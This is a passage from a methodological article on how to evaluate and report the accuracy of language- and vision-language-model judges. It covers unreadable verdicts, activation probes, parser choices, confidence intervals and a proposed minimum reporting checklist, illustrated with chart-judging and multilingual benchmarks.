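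If the labels were instead balanced between A and B, 80.26% would be strong evidence that the untuned model could compare the descriptions, and that tuning damaged either that ability or the output format. Counting how often each model answered A, B and tie, and how often each answer was correct, would settle most of this. The same counts are needed to interpret PaliGemma's 55.9%.

### Reading a preference from the model's activations

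A model might represent which answer is better without writing it down. To check, researchers record the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt, and train a small classifier called a probe to predict the better answer from them. This doesn't change the model or require it to write anything.

Li and colleagues tried this on the science questions. After the sentence about thinking step by step, comparing letter probabilities gave 45.48% accuracy, while a probe on the same activations reached 78.94%. The activations still held information that the letter probabilities did not reflect. To check that the probe wasn't just learning which letters were common, they shuffled the activations between questions on a small subset. The probe's accuracy fell from 86.25% to 33.75%, about what guessing would achieve.

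Several studies of text models also suggest that a model's activations can contain a judgment that its written answer doesn't convey. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained probes on models of up to 10 billion parameters because their written evaluations were far from those of a larger model. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026) found that, in some settings, probes judged the relevance of documents to search queries better than the written judgments of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B did. It notes that a written judgment also depends on whether the model follows the requested format. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) found that when a change of instructions alters the stated verdict, a judgment can remain readable in the activations, and that the disruption occurs late in the network. In contrast, *Do Hidden States Know More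 Than the Model Says?* (2026) answers its title question with "Mostly Not".

None of this work shows a hidden preference in a small vision-language model that fails to return pairwise verdicts. The study of science questions comes closest, but its models could answer when asked directly.

A probe can also find information that the model never uses. Even when the prompt ended normally, Li and colleagues' probe scored 3.5 points higher than the letter probabilities, so some of the probe's accuracy comes from its training. In pairwise judging, the activations probably encode which answer is longer. If people tend to prefer longer answers, a probe could score well by learning that pattern from the labels. Researchers should therefore compare the probe with a classifier given only the lengths, and test it on pairs from a different collection than the one it was trained on. A probe's failure is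 also weak evidence that the model has no preference, since the preference may exist in a form that a simple classifier can't detect.

### An order for the tests

The tests differ greatly in cost, and most judges won't need all of them. A sensible order is:

1. **Read the saved replies again**, with a more tolerant parser and then by hand. If they contain the missing verdicts, there is no need to run the model.
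2. **Ask for a named verdict** about 50 times, half of them A and half B. Then run about 50 control pairs with an obvious winner, in both orders. This takes 150 short requests and shows whether the model can write the format and make an easy comparison.
3. **Compare the letter probabilities** on 400 ordinary pairs in both orders, after prefilling the reply up to the verdict. The model has to process 800 prompts but writes nothing. If only an outside provider can run the model, this step may be impossible.
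4. **Simplify the prompt** on the same 400 pairs. Start with the model's own template if it has one, then try a single criterion, a bracketed verdict and worked examples, one change at a time.
5. **Use constrained decoding**, first with the original prompt and then with room for free reasoning before the verdict.
6. **Train a probe**, if labelled pairs and the model's activations are available.
7. **Fine-tune on the format alone**, and compare the result with a copy tuned on real labels.

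The search can stop as soon as one of steps 3 to 5 gives an accuracy clearly above chance on ordinary pairs. With 400 pairs, balanced labels and no ties, a judge with no ability will score between 45% and 55% about 95% of the time. But trying many prompts makes a lucky result more likely. The best of ten independent scores from such a judge would be about 54% on average, so a promising prompt needs a second test on pairs that weren't used to choose it.

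## How to report judge accuracy fairly

Researchers disagree about whether following the output format is part of judging. One argument for counting an unreadable reply as a wrong verdict is that anyone who runs a judge on thousands of pairs needs verdicts that a program can use. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026), which had language models judge code comments, checked whether the judges could return usable JSON before measuring how well they judged, because their practical value depends on both. Supporters can also argue that the test is fair, since every judge received the same prompt.

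Those who exclude unreadable replies can answer that the evaluator chose the parser, and that a claim about how well a model judges should be based on the judgments it made. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which tests how models assign responsibility and blame, excludes invalid replies from its agreement scores. Only 1.51% of replies were invalid. The paper also warns against assessing a model by its agreement score alone if the model seldom gives an extractable answer.

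### How well the arguments hold up

A failure rate describes one setup. Users do need usable verdicts, but most can change the prompt. Mikhailov and colleagues tried three prompts in PRIMEAPE, their multilingual benchmark of text judges. All three requested the same five verdicts in slightly different layouts. The table shows Phi-4-mini's results on the English pairs. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for A, B and tie.

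| Layout of the verdicts | Readable verdicts | Macro-F1 | Rank among 12 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered lines, long labels | 99.0% | 38.4 | 2nd |
| Bulleted lines, short labels | 52.3% | 17.5 | 11th |
| Plain lines, short labels | 99.8% | 29.9 | 9th |

Phi-4-mini ranked second among the judges with the first prompt, but a user who tried only the second prompt might have rejected it. The third prompt produced the most readable verdicts yet scored 8.5 points below the first, so readability alone doesn't explain the differences in score. Differences in the prompts' wording may also have changed the model's decisions.

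These results also weaken the argument that fairness requires giving every judge the same prompt, because an identical prompt can suit some judges much better than others. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using the same scoring rules for every model but deciding whether the prompts must match based on the purpose of the test. Poor results with an unsuitable prompt are little evidence of what a model could do with a suitable one.

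Even the choice of a common prompt can favour some judges. Mikhailov and colleagues chose theirs by a vote, with each judge's vote going to the prompt that gave it the highest score on its readable verdicts. Unreadable replies therefore did not count against a prompt. For English, the vote selected the bulleted layout, whose average readable rate was 86.1%, compared with 91.2% and 92.9% for the other two.

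The evaluator chooses the parser, and a poor one can miss clear verdicts, but no parser can find a decision that a reply doesn't contain. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) checked 500 replies by hand and found that its parser had failed on 1.3% of them. Of these failures, 47% contained contradictory answers, 31% buried the answer in thousands of tokens, and 22% were pathological outputs such as endless repetition. The study calls the failures "genuine model issues rather than parser limitations" and excludes them from accuracy for that reason. If the model is at fault, that seems a better reason to count them, although at 1.3% the choice hardly affects the score.

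The 2025 chart study *Judging the Judges* recommends XGen-MM-3.8B as a judge for users with limited computing resources. Accuracy over all pairs supports this recommendation, which is about a working system. The study also attributes the zeros of PaliGemma and ChartGemma to poor alignment with the reference judgments. That explanation is about the models' decisions, so accuracy over all pairs does not support it.

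Accuracy over all pairs measures how well the model works together with its prompt, settings and parser. To learn how well the model itself judges, a reader needs its accuracy on readable verdicts, the number of those verdicts, and some idea of how much the unreadable replies could have changed the result.

### What PRIMEAPE and SLMJury count

Mikhailov and colleagues report three separate measures of their judges' output:

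- **Strict format compliance** is the share of replies that follow the requested format. A reply must end with one line per criterion, containing a recognised label and A, B or Tie. If the prompt did not request an explanation, the reply may contain nothing else.
- **Valid-verdict rate** is the share of expected verdicts that the parser recovers, whatever their format.
- **Rationale presence** is the share of expected verdicts that come with an explanation of at least three tokens.

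The averages over all 12 judges were as follows.

| Prompt | Strict format compliance | Valid-verdict rate | Rationale presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five criteria, verdicts only | 76.9% | 90.5% | not requested |
| Five criteria, with explanations | 81.0% | 92.2% | 90.0% |
| One criterion, verdict only | 74.4% | 91.7% | not requested |
| One criterion, with explanation | 81.3% | 92.5% | 98.7% |

Strong judges also make format errors. With one criterion and no explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 followed the format in 72.9% of replies, but the parser recovered 99.8% of its verdicts.

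Checking whether replies contain an explanation helps to identify what went wrong. When the prompt requested one verdict with an explanation, LLaMA-3.1-8B wrote an explanation 98.0% of the time but gave a valid verdict only 78.1% of the time. In at least 19.9% of cases, it must have written an explanation without a valid verdict, so those failures were not empty replies.

Of the three measures, only the valid-verdict rate directly affects accuracy, because Mikhailov and colleagues count a missing verdict as an error. With five criteria and no explanations, Phi-4-mini's accuracy was 25.7% and GPT-4o-mini's was 46.6%. Dividing by their valid-verdict rates of 62.7% and 99.3% gives accuracies of about 41% and 47% among valid verdicts, so the gap shrinks from 21 points to 6. These figures are rough because the published numbers are averages over seven languages. A judge that always declared a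 tie would have scored 47.7%, more than either model, even after this adjustment.

Publishing accuracy both over all verdicts and on valid verdicts alone can also keep readers from hastily crediting a whole improvement to readability. When Mikhailov and colleagues added explanations to the five-criterion prompt, the valid-verdict rate of the three least readable judges rose by 10.9 points and their macro-F1 by 7.0. Across all 12 judges, accuracy rose by 2.4 points over all verdicts and by 2.1 points on valid verdicts alone. The gain on valid verdicts means that either the explanations changed some decisions or the newly readable verdicts came from easier pairs.

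SLMJury, the study of small text judges by Laddha and colleagues, reports an "instruction-following rate" that is equivalent to PRIMEAPE's valid-verdict rate, not its strict format compliance. If the prompt asks for a boxed verdict and the judge instead writes "correct" in a sentence, the parser can accept the word, and the reply then counts as following instructions.

SLMJury also counts unreadable replies as wrong, so a low instruction-following rate reduces accuracy in the same way. Laddha and colleagues use raw accuracy throughout because their best judges have instruction-following rates above 99.8%. Excluding unreadable replies makes more difference for the weakest judge. With a limit of 10 tokens, LLaMA-3.2-1B scored 43.2% over all items and about 45.9% on readable verdicts.

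When judges give scores from 1 to 5, the same study drops unreadable scores before calculating correlations with the reference scores. A format failure therefore has no direct effect on these correlations, although it would lower a judge's accuracy in pairwise judging.

### Official and peer-reviewed guidance

In guidance published in July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to identify the components of the ability they want to measure, and to measure them separately or prevent them from confounding the result. For a judge, choosing an answer and reporting that choice are two such components. The guidance also recommends validating automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample. Evaluators who refine a prompt over several rounds should document each change, the reason for it and its effect.

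This guidance builds on AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited public comments on the draft until March 31, 2026. A companion NIST document on uncertainty in benchmark scores, AI 800-3, applies generalised linear mixed models to 22 language models on three benchmarks. These mixed models can account for differences in question difficulty, and AI 800-3 finds that they often quantify uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

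Bean and colleagues (2025) address format most directly. In their checklist, they ask benchmark designers to assess how format constraints affect performance and to validate automated parsing for accuracy, consistency and bias.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, deal with a later step: using an imperfect judge to estimate how often another system is correct. Their formula is:

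θ = (p + q<sub>0</sub> − 1) / (q<sub>0</sub> + q<sub>1</sub> − 1)

Here θ is the corrected estimate, p is the share of answers the judge marks as correct, q<sub>1</sub> is the judge's accuracy on correct answers, and q<sub>0</sub> is its accuracy on incorrect ones. Researchers estimate q<sub>1</sub> and q<sub>0</sub> from a sample with human labels.

The main analysis assumes that every verdict is either "correct" or "incorrect", so evaluators have to decide how to handle unreadable replies. Suppose that 75% of a system's answers are correct, and that the judge's readable verdicts are right for 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Suppose also that 20% of the judge's replies are unreadable, whether or not the answer is correct, and that the program records them as "incorrect". The judge then marks 60% of answers as correct.

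If the researchers left unreadable replies out when they estimated the judge's error rates, the formula gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 50%, which is 25 points too low. If they instead recorded those replies as "incorrect" in the labelled sample too, q<sub>1</sub> becomes 72% and q<sub>0</sub> becomes 76%, and the formula gives the right answer, 75%. Either way of handling failures can be defended, but a correction must use the same one throughout.

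### A minimum report

The following twelve items would let a reader separate most format problems from weak judgment.

| Item to publish | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| Full prompt | Whether it clearly requested the format that the parser required, and whether it allowed ties |
| Parser code | Which replies it rejects, and whether it guesses at unclear verdicts |
| Token limit | Whether a long explanation could have cut off the verdict |
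| Retries | How many attempts each judge had, and what happened after the last one |
| Readable rate for each task | Where the failures occurred |
| Accuracy over all pairs | How well the pipeline would work in use |
| Accuracy on readable verdicts, with their number | How often those verdicts were right, and how precise the figure is |
| Worst-case bounds | How far the unreadable replies could move the result |
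| Counts of A, B, tie and no verdict | Whether the judge nearly always gave the same verdict, or the parser never returned one of them |
| Consistency between the two orders | Whether decisions depended on position |
| Chance level, with label counts | Whether the judge did better than guessing |
| Raw outputs | Whether another parser or a human reader would find different verdicts |

Reports should give the readable rate separately for each task, because an average can hide a complete failure. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model almost always returned readable output in most settings but often failed to in Greek when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The same study found that some judges returned valid but empty JSON, which a report that gave only the share of valid JSON would count as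 a success.

Dividing the "no verdict" count by cause also helps. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how sensitive judges are to prompt wording, separates refusals from malformed replies. It keeps the raw text of each malformed reply and never assigns the reply to the nearest label. A program that recognises only one model family's way of refusing will report a refusal rate of zero for all the others.

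Researchers can supplement the worst-case bounds by repeating the analysis under several scoring rules. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), seven models made 52,500 yes-or-no judgments, of which 94.2% were readable. The smallest model's output was unreadable 23% of the time. Counting unreadable judgments as positive, counting them as negative, or dropping them changed a model's total error rate by at most 6.1 percentage points, and by less than 2 points for five of the seven models. This test is milder than the worst-case bounds because a single verdict applied to every unreadable reply will usually be right for some items and wrong for others.

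The simplest way to avoid the problem is to fix the format before collecting results. *Pinned and Still Unstable* checked the share of unreadable verdicts after every run and stopped if it exceeded 1%. In the final results, at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid for every judge and benchmark. The study also recommends running each judge at least five times and reporting a confidence interval for how often the verdict changes. Even at a temperature of 0, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on an average of 4.9% of comparisons in one benchmark.

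### Three chart judges in this form

The 2025 chart study by Laskar and colleagues includes sample prompts and a link to its code and judgment data. It describes the generation settings only as the Hugging Face library's defaults, so a reader cannot tell the token limit, and it does not mention retries. The table lists the other items for three of the study's judges. A dash marks a figure that cannot be determined from the published results.

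| | PaliGemma-3B | Idefics-9B | LLaVA-Critic-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format adherence, all tasks | 0.0% | 35.0% | 99.7% |
| Accuracy over all pairs, OpenCQA | 0.0% | 20.3% | 79.5% |
| Accuracy over all pairs, VisText L1 | 0.0% | 20.9% | 79.1% |
| Accuracy over all pairs, VisText L2/L3 | 0.0% | 24.3% | 77.1% |
| Readable rate, OpenCQA | — | at least 20.4% | about 98% or more |
| Accuracy on readable verdicts, OpenCQA | — | — | about 79–81% |
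| Number of readable verdicts | — | — | — |
| Worst-case range, OpenCQA | 0–100% | 20% to almost 100% | about 79–82% |
| Counts of A, B, tie and no verdict | — | — | — |
| Same decision in both orders | — | — | 60.4% |
| Chance level | — | — | — |

Some of these figures are inferences. A verdict can match a reference label only if the parser has read it, so a judge's readable rate is at least as high as its accuracy. Idefics-9B agreed with GPT-4o on 20.4% of OpenCQA pairs, so its readable rate on that task was at least 20.4%, the minimum shown in the table. The estimate for LLaVA-Critic-7B assumes that its average format adherence weights six tasks equally and that every reply in the right format contained a verdict. Under these assumptions, even if all its format errors had occurred in one task, about 98% of the replies in that task would have been readable.

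The consistency figure is missing for PaliGemma and Idefics because Laskar and colleagues measured position bias only for models with format adherence above 50%. That cutoff was sensible, but it means the worst scores have the least published evidence to explain them.

A fair summary of each model would be:

- **PaliGemma-3B:** With these prompts and this parser, PaliGemma-3B returned no correct verdicts and never followed the required format, so the test did not measure how well it compares answers about charts.
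- **Idefics-9B:** Idefics-9B returned a correct, readable verdict on only 20% to 24% of pairs, which makes it unsuitable for this pipeline, but too many of its replies may have been unreadable to assess its judgment.
- **LLaVA-Critic-7B:** LLaVA-Critic-7B agreed with the reference models on 77% to 80% of pairs, and format failures can have had little effect on this result, but its decision changed in about 40% of cases when the answers swapped places.

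Idefics-9B's accuracy on its readable OpenCQA replies depends heavily on the missing readable rate. It was 58% if the parser read 35% of the replies, but only 34% if the parser read 60%.

LLaVA-Critic-7B's measured accuracy depends far more on the source of the labels than on output format. On the L2/L3 captions, it agreed with GPT-4o on 69.0% of pairs and with LLaVA-Critic-70B on 85.1%. A report should give both figures, not just the 77.1% average.

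### Comparing two judges

To compare how well two judges decide, researchers should first use the pairs on which both gave a readable verdict. Otherwise, one judge may score higher only because its readable replies came from easier pairs. *JudgeSense* handles refusals this way, comparing judges on the items that all of them answered. It also reports results under the harshest alternative, which counts every refusal as a disagreement.

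In the earlier example, Judge X gave readable verdicts on 300 of 1,000 pairs and was right on 240, while Judge Y gave readable verdicts on all 1,000 and was right on 550. Suppose their results on the 300 pairs with readable verdicts from both judges were as follows.

| | Y right | Y wrong |
|---|---|---|
| X right | 156 | 84 |
| X wrong | 24 | 36 |

X scores 80% on the 300 shared pairs and Y scores 60%. Only the pairs that one judge got right and the other got wrong affect the difference. X alone was right on 84 pairs and Y alone on 24, so the difference is (84 − 24)/300, or 20 percentage points. Its standard error is √(84 + 24 − 60²/300)/300, or about 3.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14 to 26 points. The whole interval is above zero, so X was clearly better on these pairs.

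X's lead on the shared pairs does not make it the better judge overall. Y was right on 60% of those pairs but only 53% of the other 700, which suggests that X's readable verdicts came from somewhat easier pairs. X's worst-case range over all 1,000 pairs is 24% to 94%, which includes Y's 55%. The report should therefore give X's lead on the shared pairs and state that Y works better in this pipeline, but not rank their overall judging ability.

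Without further assumptions, we can safely rank two judges' ability over all pairs only if one's lower bound is above the other's upper bound by more than sampling error could explain. LLaVA-Critic-7B is far ahead of Idefics-9B in the chart pipeline, but by this rule we can't tell from the published figures which model judges better. PaliGemma probably has no readable verdicts to compare with either model's.

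Sampling error can also make small differences meaningless, even when every verdict is readable. *Pinned and Still Unstable* tested this for rankings of ten models by drawing 20,000 random samples of prompts, with the same prompts for both models in a comparison. It treated two neighbours in a ranking as indistinguishable if the higher one kept its lead in fewer than 95% of the samples. Under its main judge, four to six of the nine neighbouring pairs were indistinguishable, depending on the benchmark. The same method works for comparing judges. If a benchmark contains translations of the same pair, they should be drawn together because they are not independent evidence.

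When there are many judges, few pairs may have readable verdicts from all of them. If 12 judges each return readable verdicts on 90% of pairs, and their failures are independent, only about 28% of pairs remain. One judge with no readable verdicts would leave no pairs. It is better to compare the judges two at a time and publish, beside each result, the number of pairs that both judges answered readably.
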